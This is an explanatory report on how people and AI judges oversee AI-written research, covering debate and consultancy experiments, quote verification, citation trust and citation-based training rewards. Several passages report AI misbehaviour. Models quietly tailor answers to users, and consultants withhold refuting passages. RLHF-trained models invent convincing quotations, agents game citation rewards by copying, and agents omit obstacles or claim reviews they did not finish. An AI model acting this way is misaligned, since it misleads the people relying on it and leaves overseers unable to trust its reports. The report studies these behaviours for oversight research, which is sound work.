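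Predicting unusual behaviour is harder. Karvonen and colleagues found many cases in which the cause was hard to predict even from the model's visible reasoning. Three tools for reading a model's internal activity also did not help an AI predict which edits would change the model's behaviour. The researchers deliberately looked for unexpected behaviour, so their cases are harder than average, but they may also be the cases an overseer most needs to understand.

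The real basis for a conclusion can also reveal a motive behind the choice of evidence. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, gave 15 open-weight models contested questions, such as whether a county should resettle Afghan refugees, along with signs of the user's own leanings. They counted the answers that took the user's side without any decision to do so appearing in the reasoning. For every model, such answers were more common when the signs came from a tool, for instance in retrieved emails, than when they were in the user's message, by 3 to 21 percentage points. Each question had two sides, so some of these answers may have matched the user's view by chance.

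Reading the reasoning did little to help detect the tailoring. GPT-5.6 Luna, acting as a monitor, ranked a tailored answer above an untailored one about 72% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Access to the reasoning improved this by at most two percentage points, and made no detectable difference when the preference came from a tool. Reasoning can even look responsible to someone who hasn't seen the original instruction when the model has departed from it. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) describes this in an older Claude model, which was working with opposing sources and judged the safety of the material instead of doing the task it had been set.

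Suppose the agent that wrote the drug report could read the doctor's emails, and they showed that she already favoured drug B. Comparing the recommendation with both papers would show that the report left out the trial in over-60s, but not why. To find out whether the emails were the reason, the overseer could rerun the agent several times without them and see whether the trial appears in the report. If it does, the agent's other reports to the same doctor need checking too.

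## Judges who can verify the quotes but not the judgment

Software can confirm that a quotation is genuine, but the overseer still has to decide what it proves. Researchers have studied this with human and AI judges who could trust that the quotes were genuine but could not read the source. The expert who chose the quotes was sometimes arguing for a wrong answer.

### A model that cannot misquote

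*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, a DeepMind model trained to back each answer with an exact quote. The system sends the question to Google and gives the results to the model, which writes a claim, the title of a page and a passage from that page. Software restricts the model's output while it quotes, so the passage always matches the page word for word.

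Human raters called an answer plausible if it was a reasonable reply, and supported if the quote convinced them that the whole answer was true. On 115 factual questions from a filtered set called Natural Questions, the best version of GopherCite gave answers that were both plausible and supported 80% of the time. Answers and evidence chosen by human annotators scored 83.5%. On questions that asked for an explanation, GopherCite scored 67%.

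Menick and colleagues also used TruthfulQA, a test whose questions are likely to make models repeat falsehoods. For one set of ratings, raters judged the answers with their quotes. For the other, raters compared the answers alone with lists of correct and incorrect answers. The table includes Gopher, which gave no quotes and was the model the researchers used to build GopherCite.

| Rating on TruthfulQA | Gopher | GopherCite |
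|---|---|---|
| Plausible and supported | not applicable | 59.3% |
| Truthful and informative | 21.2% | 22.2% |
| Truthful | 31.0% | 22.4% |
| Informative | 82.2% | 96.9% |

Learning to quote barely changed the share of answers that were both truthful and informative. The share of truthful answers fell because true but uninformative answers dropped from 9.8% with Gopher to 0.2% with GopherCite, which makes the fall less alarming. It is more worrying that 59.3% of GopherCite's answers were rated plausible and supported, but only 22.4% were truthful. At least 36.9% of its answers must have satisfied the raters who saw the quotes and still been untrue.

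For example, when asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. When asked what firemen do to houses containing controversial books, it answered "burn them" and quoted a summary of the novel *Fahrenheit 451*. The raters' comments suggest they knew such answers were not literally true, but their training had not covered slogans, satire or fiction. The format also made a true answer difficult, because the model has nothing to quote if no page states that Red Bull can't make people grow wings.

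A reader can spot these mistakes without seeing the rest of the page. Cherry-picking is harder to notice, because the raters saw only the page's title and the passage the model had selected. Menick and colleagues give the example of an answer citing one study when several others failed to replicate it. They suggest adding a second AI that looks for quotes against the claim.

### One expert or two

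*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested whether an opposing expert helps. Each question was about a science-fiction story and had a right answer and a tempting wrong one. The experts, copies of GPT-4 Turbo, could read the story, but the judge could not. General knowledge was little help because the stories were invented.

The researchers compared consultancy with debate. In a consultancy, one expert answers questions and argues for an assigned answer, which is wrong half the time. In a debate, two experts argue for opposing answers. Each lasted three rounds and had a limit of 900 words in total. Software compared every quotation with the story, ignoring capitals and punctuation, and marked exact matches as verified. The table gives the share of questions judges answered correctly.

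| Help available | Human judges | AI judges |
|---|---|---|
| No expert | 60% | 48% |
| One consultant | 78% | 54% |
| Two debaters | 88% | 76% |

Guessing would score 50%. An AI judge that could read the story scored 92.5%, and in earlier research people with the text answered 89% of similar questions correctly. Debate therefore brought human judges close to the accuracy of readers, though the main human experiment used only 47 questions and 21 judges. Judges who could question the debaters did no better than those who only read the transcript.

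The 78% for consultancy is an average over right and wrong consultants. A judge can score well with a right consultant by believing it, so the wrong consultants are the ones that test oversight. Khan and colleagues found that human judges struggled in those cases. Even if the judges were right every time the consultant was, a 78% average means they were right in at least 56% of cases when it was wrong. They therefore accepted between 22% and 44% of the wrong answers, although they could see which quotes were genuine.

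### The quote the judge never saw

Khan and colleagues read the transcripts of all 161 wrong human judgments and recorded the causes, sometimes more than one per case. In 74% of the failed consultancies, the judge could not get the key evidence from the consultant, which quoted passages that seemed to fit its answer and avoided those that would have refuted it. Only 14% of the failures involved a judge who trusted a consultant with no plausible evidence, and 4% involved a judge who drew an invalid inference.

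Asking the consultant for the missing evidence often failed. If a consultant offers no evidence against its own answer, the judge can't tell whether none exists or the consultant is hiding it.

A doctor reading the invented drug report would be in the same position if she could not open the two papers. A consultant assigned to recommend drug B for all adults could quote the hospital figures for patients aged 18 to 60. If she asked about older patients, the consultant could quote the recommended dose and argue that the benefit should carry over. Software would verify both quotes. An opponent with access to the same papers could quote the trial in patients over 60.

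An opposing debater helps the judge only if it finds the right passage. In 67% of the failed debates, the debater with the right answer chose its quotes poorly, and in 25% the judge misread the debate or overlooked key evidence. The judge's invalid logic contributed to 2%.

The experiment therefore mainly tests how missing passages affect judges. The judges usually went wrong because they lacked a passage, and seldom because they reasoned badly from the ones they had. The experiment provides much less evidence about whether a judge can recognise a bad inference when no passage is missing.

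### Why persuasive consultants do more harm

The researchers then made the experts more persuasive. An expert wrote up to 32 versions of an argument, and a model that had not read the story chose the one most likely to convince a judge. The choice did not depend on which answer was right. This selection made AI judges less accurate in consultancies and more accurate in debates.

The arithmetic of a consultancy helps explain the difference. Let *r* be the share of right consultants that the judge believes, and *w* the share of wrong ones. Since each kind makes up half the cases,

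accuracy = ½ × *r* + ½ × (1 − *w*) = ½ + ½ × (*r* − *w*)

The judge's accuracy depends only on the gap between *r*, the share of right consultants the judge believes, and *w*, the share of wrong ones the judge believes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half the consultants are right, *r* is 90% and *w* is 34%. Accuracy is then 78%. If better arguments raise *r* to 95% and *w* to 55%, accuracy falls to 70%. If consultants always persuaded the judge, accuracy would be 50%.

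In the experiment, selection helped consultants arguing for wrong answers more than those arguing for correct ones. Khan and colleagues suggest that models trained on human approval already argue well for correct answers, so the wrong side had more room to improve.

The judge in a debate has to choose one expert over the other, so accuracy is the share of debates won by the expert with the right answer. Selection improved both debaters, but it helped the one with the right answer more, probably because anyone giving a false account of the story faces an opponent who can quote any passage against it. Greater skill may help a liar leave out the decisive quote more smoothly, but it also makes the opponent more likely to supply it.

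Repeated judging did not make up for the lack of an opponent. Taking the majority verdict from several runs of an AI judge raised accuracy by about four percentage points in debates but slightly lowered it in consultancies. Every run used the same transcript, so repeating the judgment could not supply the missing passage.

### Debate depends on checking the quotes

The researchers also tested the quotes and the arguments separately, again with AI judges. Without quotes, accuracy fell in both debates and consultancies because experts on the wrong side could lie more easily. With quotes alone, accuracy was much higher than with quotes and arguments together. The experts' arguments therefore helped the wrong side on balance, even though the judge could see which quotes were genuine.

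People also seemed to treat the quotes as the more reliable part. In a survey during the project, 13 of 16 human judges said they relied mostly on quotes. An overseer might benefit from reading the verified passages before the AI's argument, though the researchers did not test this order.

A verification mark helps only if the judge pays attention to it. With the researchers' early instructions, an AI judge believed unverified quotes as readily as verified ones. It began to discount the unverified quotes after the researchers explained the marks more explicitly and told it to consider them.

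Khan and colleagues limit their conclusions to settings where the experts can present verified evidence. Without verification, a debater could invent a version of the story in which its answer was right, and a judge who couldn't read the story would have no way to find out. An overseer who adopted this kind of debate would therefore still need to check the evidence.

A story is also an unusually convenient source because it is complete and whatever it establishes about its characters is true for the purposes of the question. A research agent's sources can be wrong or disagree, and the decisive one may be missing from the collection both debaters use. The researchers leave open how well debate would work on a scientific question that requires quoting a large body of literature.

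### When people argue the wrong side

In an earlier experiment with the same kind of stories, the best advocates were human. For *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) recruited 19 people, 12 of them from New York University's student debate team, to act as both experts and judges. Judges chose the right answer in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. When a human consultant argued for the wrong answer, the judge accepted it 40% of the time.

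Judges in consultancies saw more of the story in verified quotes than judges in debates did, an average of 5.8% compared with 3.5%, but still did worse. Michael and colleagues suggest that a lone consultant has to quote heavily because the judge has little other reason to believe them. In a debate, a claim gains credibility when a well-informed opponent fails to refute it. An overseer therefore shouldn't take many accurate quotes as a sign that the conclusion is sound, especially if one side chose them all.

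The results were different when GPT-4 replaced the human experts. Judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies, a difference well within chance. They did better when GPT-4 argued for the wrong answer (87%) than for the right one (74%), perhaps because it lied unconvincingly. GPT-4 also debated poorly, with 35% of the text it quoted in debates repeating earlier quotes, compared with 3% for people.

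A strong advocate may fool a judge who would see through a weaker one. Khan and colleagues later found that debate had a clear advantage over consultancy when they used GPT-4 Turbo with selected arguments.

The comparison between human debates and consultancies was not fully controlled. The researchers began collecting debates in February 2023 but did not develop the consultancy format until June, and the group of participants changed in the meantime. The difference of ten percentage points is only just statistically significant (p = 0.04).

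Debate also left judges overconfident. When they were at least 95% confident, they were right 88% of the time. In a quarter of the failed debates, the judge had decided after one round, before either debater could answer the other. Requiring a second round would be an easy fix.

### Judges who have the evidence but lack the skill

An overseer may have every relevant fact and still be unable to follow the argument. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) covered this case as well in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro played the experts, and the judges were three weaker AI models and Gemini 1.5 Pro itself. For some questions, only the experts could read an article containing the evidence. For others, in subjects such as mathematics, logic and science, the judge had the same information as the experts.

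Judges did better with debates than with consultancies on both kinds of question. When they lacked the article, most also did better with a debate than with no help. But every judge did best when it could read the article itself, so even a weak judge gained more from the source than from passages that two stronger models selected.

When the judge was missing no information, debate offered little or no advantage over letting the judge answer alone. GPT-3.5 did somewhat better with a debate, and the change for Gemini 1.0 Pro could have been due to chance. Gemma 7B, the weakest judge, and Gemini 1.5 Pro both did worse. Gemini 1.5 Pro was judging copies of itself, so the debaters were no more skilled than the judge.

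The researchers examined 12 logic problems that the strongest judge got wrong after a debate, and found that the judge's own logical errors caused 11 of the mistakes. The losing debater had often pointed out the flaw in its opponent's argument, but the judge did not use this. An opponent could fix the main problem with the stories by supplying a passage, whereas in the logic problems the judge already had the explanation and needed the skill to recognise that it was right.

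Twelve transcripts from one 2024 model can't establish how common this is. Pham and colleagues' results suggest that recent models are much better at finding faulty inferences, so they would probably make fewer of these errors. But the cases show that a judge can have sound evidence and a correct objection and still accept a bad argument.

Kenton and colleagues also question how far the story experiments apply to more capable AI systems. They note that, in the test with quotes alone, verification seems to have improved accuracy more than argument did. If a future AI differs from its overseer in reasoning ability, and not just in what it has read, there may be no quote that settles the question.

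### An AI that chooses its own answer

A consultant that is wrong half the time is a deliberately harsh test, since a real AI will usually give its own best answer. Kenton and colleagues therefore also analysed the cases in which the consultant was assigned the same answer it gave when asked directly. For questions with an article, this answer was right 88% of the time.

A lone consultant then convinced the judges about as often when it was wrong as when it was right. A judge who accepted every answer would be right 88% of the time and catch none of the errors.

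With an opponent, judges were much better at noticing when the expert had chosen wrongly, but they also rejected more right answers. On questions with an article, they were less accurate overall than with the consultant alone.

Suppose an AI gives 88 right answers and 12 wrong ones (the numbers are invented). An overseer who accepts them all makes 12 mistakes. With a debate, the overseer catches 6 of the wrong answers but rejects 9 of the right ones, making 15 mistakes in all. The debate is still worthwhile if accepting a wrong answer does more than one and a half times as much harm as rejecting a right one. That may well be true for advice about medicines, but probably not for trivia.

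### Claims on which people already have opinions

The judges in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) already had views on the subject, unlike people judging questions about an unfamiliar story. They assessed 121 claims about COVID-19, such as whether home-made cloth masks block less than surgical ones. Half of the 68 judges held mainstream views about the disease and half were sceptical of those views. GPT-4o played the experts and had to cite the reference sources it used. The judges gave a verdict before and after the exchange.

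Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%. In consultancies, accuracy went from 61.4% to 60.0%, the net result of two large changes in opposite directions. The table shows the results separately for consultants who were right and consultants who were wrong, using the session counts in the paper.

| Consultant's position | Sessions | Judge right before | Judge right after |
|---|---|---|---|
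| Right | 218 | 62% | 84% |
| Wrong | 230 | 61% | 37% |

When the AI consultant was wrong, judges ended up with the false position in 63% of sessions. Only 49% of the judges who started with the right answer kept it. Consulting one AI therefore helped people about as much when it was right as it harmed them when it was wrong.

In consultancies, accuracy fell from 63.4% to 56.0% among people with mainstream views but rose from 59.3% to 64.3% among sceptics. In debates, both groups improved by about seven percentage points. The advantage of debate over consultancy was clear for the mainstream group, but the smaller advantage for sceptics could be due to chance.

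Debate also made judges less likely to abandon a correct answer. Those with mainstream views did so in 8.6% of debates and 22.9% of consultancies. Still, the judges were wrong in about three debates out of ten, and in both formats the most confident judges tended to be overconfident.

Rahman and colleagues tested AI judges on the same claims. GPT-4o was right in 69.8% of debates, about the same as people. When the researchers gave it the background and beliefs of the human participants, and let the debaters see this profile, its accuracy rose to 78.5%. The same model's accuracy as a judge can thus depend on its instructions.

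### Stronger debaters and doubtful judges

AI systems have become better advocates since GPT-4 did poorly in 2023. In *This House Debates AI*, published in 2026, Llama 3.1 405B took part in 100 formal debates against 20 experienced human debaters. Independent raters gave it the win in 51.2%, and its average score ranked sixth among the 21 debaters. The raters judged the quality of the debating, so the result doesn't show whether they could tell which side was right. It does mean an overseer can no longer count on an AI to argue badly for a false conclusion.

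Skill at persuading people doesn't guarantee skill at judging arguments. *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs* (2025) tested models both as participants in informal debates with people and as evaluators of debates. The models often changed the minds of participants and audiences, although people were more critical when they knew or suspected they were dealing with an AI. When the models evaluated debates, their agreement with people was close to chance. They also could not reliably tell whether an argument had premises to support it, which a judge of inferences needs to establish first.

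Better debaters may not make up for weak judges. Kenton and colleagues found that stronger debaters raised accuracy only modestly when the judge lacked an article, and made less difference when the judge already had all the information. The AI experts in the four oversight experiments date from 2024 or earlier. If the pattern Khan and colleagues found still holds, a more persuasive model working alone will convince its judges of more wrong conclusions, unless the judges improve too.

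## How citations affect readers, AI judges and training

The judges in the debate experiments could see which quotations were genuine. Someone reading an ordinary AI answer sees only a number or a link and usually doesn't follow it, but the citation can still make the answer seem more trustworthy. Developers train models on scores that depend on people's approval or on citations, so features that persuade readers or judges may become more common in later models.

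### Citations that few readers check

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people each ask a chatbot ten questions of their own. GPT-4 wrote the answers, which the software cut to at most three sentences. The researchers randomly assigned each person to see no citations, one or five. Some participants got links from a web search for pages relevant to the answer, while others got links the search had found for earlier participants' questions. Moving the mouse over a citation showed its web address.

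Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The average was 7.73 with no citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five, and the difference between one and five could easily be due to chance. After adjusting for demographics, relevant citations added 0.39 points to an answer's rating and random ones added 0.13.

The paper's evidence that random citations raised trust is weak, although its summary states that they did. The gain was 0.13, which is too small to distinguish from chance given how much the ratings varied. The analysis also treated all 3,040 ratings as independent, even though each person gave about ten, so the result for relevant citations is also less certain than it looks.

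Participants checked the address for only 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations (9.8%). They tended to trust the answers they checked less than the others, but checking may not have been the cause, since people who doubt an answer have more reason to check it. Answers whose random citations they had checked had an average trust rating of 7.55, about the same as answers with no citations. Seeing an irrelevant address did not measurably lower their trust in the chatbot's later answers.

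### A larger experiment on AI search

In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) controlled the questions as well as the citations. They showed 4,927 American adults Google's AI answers to nine queries on subjects such as gun control, vaccines and inflation. Participants rated how accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy each answer was, and the researchers averaged the five ratings into a trust score from 1 to 7.

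People who saw clickable references trusted the answers 0.091 points more than people who saw the same text without them. The effect is small but probably real. When the researchers simulated randomly reassigning people to groups, a difference this large rarely arose (p = 0.03).

To test whether readers notice bad references, Li and Aral replaced one link in some of the answers with a broken or irrelevant one. Trust in these answers was only 0.021 points lower, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers conclude that references build trust even when they are invalid. However, they replaced only one link per answer, so the result may not apply to an answer whose references are all invented.

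One of Google's original answers happened to contain an error. Asked about government policy to fight inflation, Google's AI included higher public spending and lower taxes, which are measures against deflation, and cited an article on how governments fight deflation. References significantly increased trust in this answer too, although readers could have noticed the mismatch by opening the article.

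Signs of doubt lowered trust by more than references raised it. Another group saw some statements highlighted in green, which meant Google had found similar content, and others in orange, which meant it had found conflicting content or none. Trust was 0.157 points lower in this group than among people who saw plain text. Within the group, answers with only orange highlighting scored 0.338 points lower than answers with both colours. A company that wanted its answers to seem trustworthy would therefore have a reason to show references and hide doubts.

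Neither experiment tested whether citations make readers more likely to accept a bad inference. In the drug report, accurate citations for the trial and the dose might make the uncited recommendation look better supported than it is. To find out, researchers would have to keep the evidence accurate and vary whether the conclusion followed from it.

### Models given a claim and a citation

An AI judge may also treat a citation as a reason to accept or reject a claim. In *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar (2026) tested how citations affect models' responses to claims. They added real or fabricated citations to 110,282 true and false claims about general knowledge, science, law and medicine. This gave 220,564 prompts, about 55,000 for each of the four combinations of claim and citation. The models also saw the claims without citations.

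Each citation gave an author, a publication such as a journal, and a year, but no text from the source. A "real" citation pointed to a publication that exists but might not support the claim. In half the pairings, the citation came from a different field.

Three models answered all the prompts, and four answered a sample of about 15,000. Another model, Qwen3-8B, was given the correct true-or-false label for each claim and marked the responses that contained false information. The table shows the percentage of each model's responses in the sample that were marked, for all seven models.

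| Model | True claim, no citation | True claim, fabricated citation | False claim, no citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.8% | 43.8% | 39.9% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 17.6% | 37.3% | 21.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 32.1% | 47.1% | 17.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 12.5% | 22.7% | 11.2% |
| Phi-4 Mini | 35.9% | 40.6% | 21.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 20.0% | 24.1% | 42.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 13.0% | 16.3% | 19.4% |

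With a fabricated citation, every model made more errors on true claims. The increase was about 3 percentage points for DeepSeek V3.2 and more than 20 for Llama 3.1 8B. Khurana and colleagues call fabricated citations the worst condition for every model, but in their table, Gemma 3 4B and DeepSeek V3.2 made more errors on false claims with no citation than with a fabricated one.

On false claims, fabricated citations reduced the errors of Llama, Claude and GPT-5.4 mini by 6.5 to 13.9 points, but increased those of Phi-4 Mini and the two Gemma models by up to 4.6 points. DeepSeek's error rate barely changed. The researchers attribute the errors on true claims to the authority of the citation. For Llama, Claude and GPT-5.4 mini, it is at least as good an explanation that the models treated an unfamiliar reference as a reason to reject the claim. That would reduce errors on false claims and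 increase them on true ones.

Real citations also increased errors on true claims for six of the seven models, by as much as 15.6 points for GPT-5.4 mini. Many of these citations were unrelated to the claim, so the result doesn't show that relevant citations do harm. The publication's prestige made no consistent difference. A made-up article in an obscure journal had about the same effect as one in a famous journal.

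The models in this benchmark were answering prompts, not grading another model's work, and they could not read the sources. A judge that has the source text can base its verdict on that text. The results are still a reason to test whether a judge reacts to the mere presence of a reference. An overseer could run the judge on the same claims and source text with and without the reference details, and examine the cases where the verdict changes.

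### Training on human approval

Many developers train models on people's judgments using reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate or compare answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their preferences. Developers then train the first model to produce answers that the reward model scores higher.

People can approve a wrong answer, so higher approval doesn't have to come from better answers. Let *c* be the share of a model's answers that are correct, *a* the share of correct answers that people approve, and *f* the share of wrong answers they approve, also called the false positive rate. Then

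approval = *c* × *a* + (1 − *c*) × *f*

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% of a model's answers are correct (*c*), and that evaluators approve 80% of its correct answers (*a*) and 40% of its wrong ones (*f*). The overall approval rate is 64%. If the model learns to defend its wrong answers more convincingly and *f* rises to 65%, overall approval reaches 74% without any more correct answers. To reach 74% through accuracy alone, the model would have to answer correctly 85% of the time.

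*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) found this pattern in two small models that are now several generations old. One answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and the other wrote programs. Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer, with the passage available, and ten minutes to judge a program, which they could run. The researchers knew the right answers and compared the evaluators' verdicts on each model's work before and after the model's training.

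For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other on general preferences from a public chatbot-comparison site. They had too few human ratings to train a reward model for programming, so they rewarded programs that passed two simple tests, much like those the evaluators wrote. The table shows the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted.

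| Task and reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The increases in the paper's summary, 24.1% for reading and 18.3% for programming, are percentage points from the first and third rows. In relative terms, each rate rose by about 60%. Overall approval also rose, by 6.0 to 14.3 points, while the share of correct answers barely changed.

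The reading model invented evidence both before and after training, but the evidence it invented after training was more convincing. In an argument about open-access publishing, the trained model made up quotations containing economic statistics, and an evaluator cited the statistics as a reason to agree. The trained model also selected genuine fragments of a passage that seemed to favour a wrong answer. Some of its arguments were coherent overall but contained subtle errors about cause and effect. Quote-checking software would catch the invented quotations but not the selective quotations or the errors about cause and effect.

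The choice of reward seems to have caused much of the problem. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correct answers directly, accuracy improved and the models' wrong answers misled evaluators far less often. They could do this because they already knew the answers, but the developer of a research agent often has no known correct answer to compare a recommendation with.

### Training on citation scores

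A developer can instead reward an agent for good citations, which are easier to check. *DeepRubric*, a method for training deep research agents, uses this formula for the citation part of its reward, as given in *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026):

citation reward = 0.6 × support score + 0.4 × format score

If both scores run from 0 to 1, well-formatted citations that support nothing still earn 0.4. An AI judge measures support by comparing each cited statement with a snippet of its source. The judge's instructions describe a fully supported statement and its snippet as "almost identical", so an agent could score well by copying. The drug report would earn credit for its statements about the trial and the dose, and the formula would not penalise it for leaving out the trial in over-60s.

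Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) also write in *DR Tulu* that an agent can raise its citation score without writing better reports, for example by copying. They trained DR Tulu, one of the agents in the SmoothScore study, with rewards for citations, searching and formatting, and with a set of criteria for each question. During training, another model compared the agent's answers and kept adding criteria, including penalties for tricks such as copying.

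This training raised DR Tulu's citation precision by 25.2 percentage points and its citation recall by 20.0 on a test about scientific literature. The citation reward may have contributed little. When Shao and colleagues split a training run in two and turned that reward off in one branch, both versions performed about equally well. They credit the question-specific criteria for the gains.

Better citations did not guarantee better answers. On 47 questions about disease-causing gene variants, DR Tulu was competitive on whether its sources supported its statements, but it included fewer of the facts that experts expected than GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro with search did. The SmoothScore study also found that most of DR Tulu's conclusions were materially smoothed, but it has no comparable figure from before the training, so it doesn't show whether the training increased or reduced smoothing.

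### Rewarding citations only when the answer is right

Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining the Evidence*, made the citation reward depend on the answer. They trained agents on questions that require several linked facts. For example, a question might ask who directed the film whose lead actor was born in a certain village. The agent has to find the actor, then the film, then the director. A judge checks three things about each fact:

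1. The agent has named the people or things involved.
2. The pages it cited support the fact.
3. The fact connects to the final answer, directly or through other supported facts.

The evidence score is the share of facts that pass all three checks. If *A* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *E* is the evidence score, scaled against the best attempt at the same question, then

reward = 0.7 × *A* + 0.3 × *A* × *E*

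A wrong answer scores 0, however good its citations are. A correct answer scores at least 0.7, and the rest of its score depends on the evidence. The table shows how changes to this rule affected a small model's average accuracy on four tests of difficult searches.

| Training reward | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Correct answer only | 28.7% |
| Correct answer plus evidence, as in the formula | 36.6% |
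| Same, but evidence need not connect to the answer | 31.9% |
| Same, but the evidence score gets a weight of 0.5 | 32.4% |
| Same, but wrong answers also earn credit for evidence | 27.1% |

The full rule improved accuracy by about 8 points. Without the connection check, the agent learned to collect credit for facts unrelated to its answer. In the film example, it might name a different actor from the same village and cite a page that confirms the birthplace. When wrong answers could also earn credit for evidence, the agent did slightly worse than with no citation reward.

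On questions that all versions of a larger model could solve, training that rewarded only correct answers reduced the average number of supported facts from 6.2 to 5.3 out of about 10. Training with the full rule raised it to 6.6. When only correct answers were rewarded, the agent tended to rely on the last few clues in a question and skip the rest.

Zhang and colleagues also had their agents write long research reports, and an AI judge graded them. The larger model's overall score was 39.3 out of 100 after training on correct answers alone and 42.0 with the evidence reward, so some of the benefit carried over to reports. But the connection check requires only that two facts share a person or thing. In the drug report, the trial and the recommendation are both about drugs A and B, so such a check could link them even though the recommendation goes too far.

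### Rewarding calibrated conclusions

A conclusion is calibrated if its confidence matches how likely it is to be true. A developer can reward this directly by having the model state a probability *q* and subtracting a penalty:

penalty = (*q* − *y*)²

Here *y* is 1 if the conclusion turns out to be true and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose conclusions of a certain kind are true 70% of the time. A model that always states 100% has an average penalty of 0.30, while one that always states 70% has an average penalty of 0.21. Stating 70% gives the lowest possible average penalty, so the model gains nothing by exaggerating its confidence.

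This rule requires someone to find out whether each conclusion was true, which is easy for a film director's name but hard for advice on which drug to prefer. A developer could instead have a judge compare the conclusion with all the cited documents, as SmoothScore does, though the agent might then learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. Training on approval ratings could have the opposite effect if raters react to doubt as Li and Aral's participants did.

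The training experiments do not show whether better citations lead to better-calibrated conclusions. Zhang and colleagues found that a citation reward tied to correct answers improved accuracy, and Shao and colleagues improved citations and report quality together. Their main tests grade answers and reports but do not separately score whether each conclusion is as cautious as its sources warrant. A direct test would be to train two copies of an agent, one with the citation reward and one without, and compare how often their conclusions overstate the evidence.

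## What laboratories, courts and publishers check

AI laboratories, courts and publishers all oversee AI-written work. The four questions asked of the drug report apply to them too: whether each source exists, whether it supports the statement, what is missing, and whether the conclusion follows. All three act against false statements or invented references. A US federal rule on expert witnesses goes furthest in testing conclusions, but it doesn't cover most AI-written material.

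### Laboratories' system cards

A system card is a laboratory's report on its tests of a new model. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the section on hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) contains one test. OpenAI took ChatGPT conversations in which users had reported a factual error, then measured how often a new model made any error in the same conversations and how often it repeated the reported one. Astra made substantially fewer errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

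OpenAI cautions that these conversations are unusually error-prone. They are also unusual because a user has to notice an error before reporting it. A doctor who accepts the recommendation in the drug report will not report it as an error, so the test is unlikely to include that kind of mistake.

Other tests in the card compare a model's account of its work with what it did. In one, the search tool is unavailable and the model's final message has to disclose this. At the highest reasoning setting, Sol's messages omitted the disclosure ten times as often as Astra's. In another test, which used coding tasks chosen to elicit dishonesty, Sol misrepresented its work four times as often as Astra.

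Later models did worse on a related measure. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that in two tests the new models more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) also relays OpenAI's finding that the new Astra showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested, so its behavior in tests may be less representative of its behavior elsewhere.

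If an agent doesn't report an obstacle, readers may miss a gap in the evidence. Suppose the agent that wrote the drug report could open only the first pages of the dosage study, which give the dose. Unless the agent mentions this, its recommendation appears to take account of both papers in full, and the doctor won't know that the unread pages may contain something relevant.

Researchers outside the laboratories have found that AI agents often leave reviews incomplete without telling the user. In *Frontier coding agents claim work they didn't do*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 agents to review collections of code or text, then compared their reports with logs of their work. In two-thirds of the runs, the agent left some files unopened, and in about four-fifths of those it did not tell the user. Just over half of all runs therefore gave the user an incomplete review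 without warning. Agents missed planted defects almost twice as often in runs where they overclaimed as in runs where they opened every file.

OpenAI comes closer to testing judgment with HealthBench, a set of health conversations that it built with 262 doctors. The doctors wrote more than 48,000 criteria for good responses, and an AI model grades other models' answers against them. A criterion for the question about drugs A and B could penalise an answer that recommends drug B to a 75-year-old. On HealthBench Professional, a version for clinicians' work, Astra scored 64.7 and Sol 60.5. Longer answers tend to meet more criteria, so OpenAI deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters above 2,000. Astra's answers averaged 3,185 characters, so the deduction lowered its score from 68.2 to 64.7.

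This approach needs experts to write new criteria for every conversation. It also combines facts, omissions and inferences in a single score.

Anthropic and Google have also published tests of factual accuracy. In November 2025, Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.5 reported how often the model answered short factual questions correctly, answered them wrongly or declined to answer. Google's card for Gemini 3 Pro, from the same month, included FACTS, a group of tests that covers whether an answer sticks to a supplied document. Both companies have released several models since and may now measure different things.

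None of these factuality and honesty tests gives a separate score for whether a conclusion follows from accurately cited evidence. The laboratories may still have such a test, since they also run evaluations they don't publish. Suitable tests exist. SmoothScore measures overstated conclusions, and GRACE measures how well models find faulty inferences. A laboratory could report either in its next card.

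### Invented cases in court

Courts punish lawyers for invented citations. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a filing that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. Some judges have since decided that fines are not enough. In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), a federal judge in Alabama publicly reprimanded three lawyers and removed them from the case.

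Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, keeps a public database of court decisions about AI-invented material. By November 2025 it held more than 500 cases and was growing by several a day. It covers only filings in which someone noticed the problem and a court responded, so the true number of filings with invented material must be higher.

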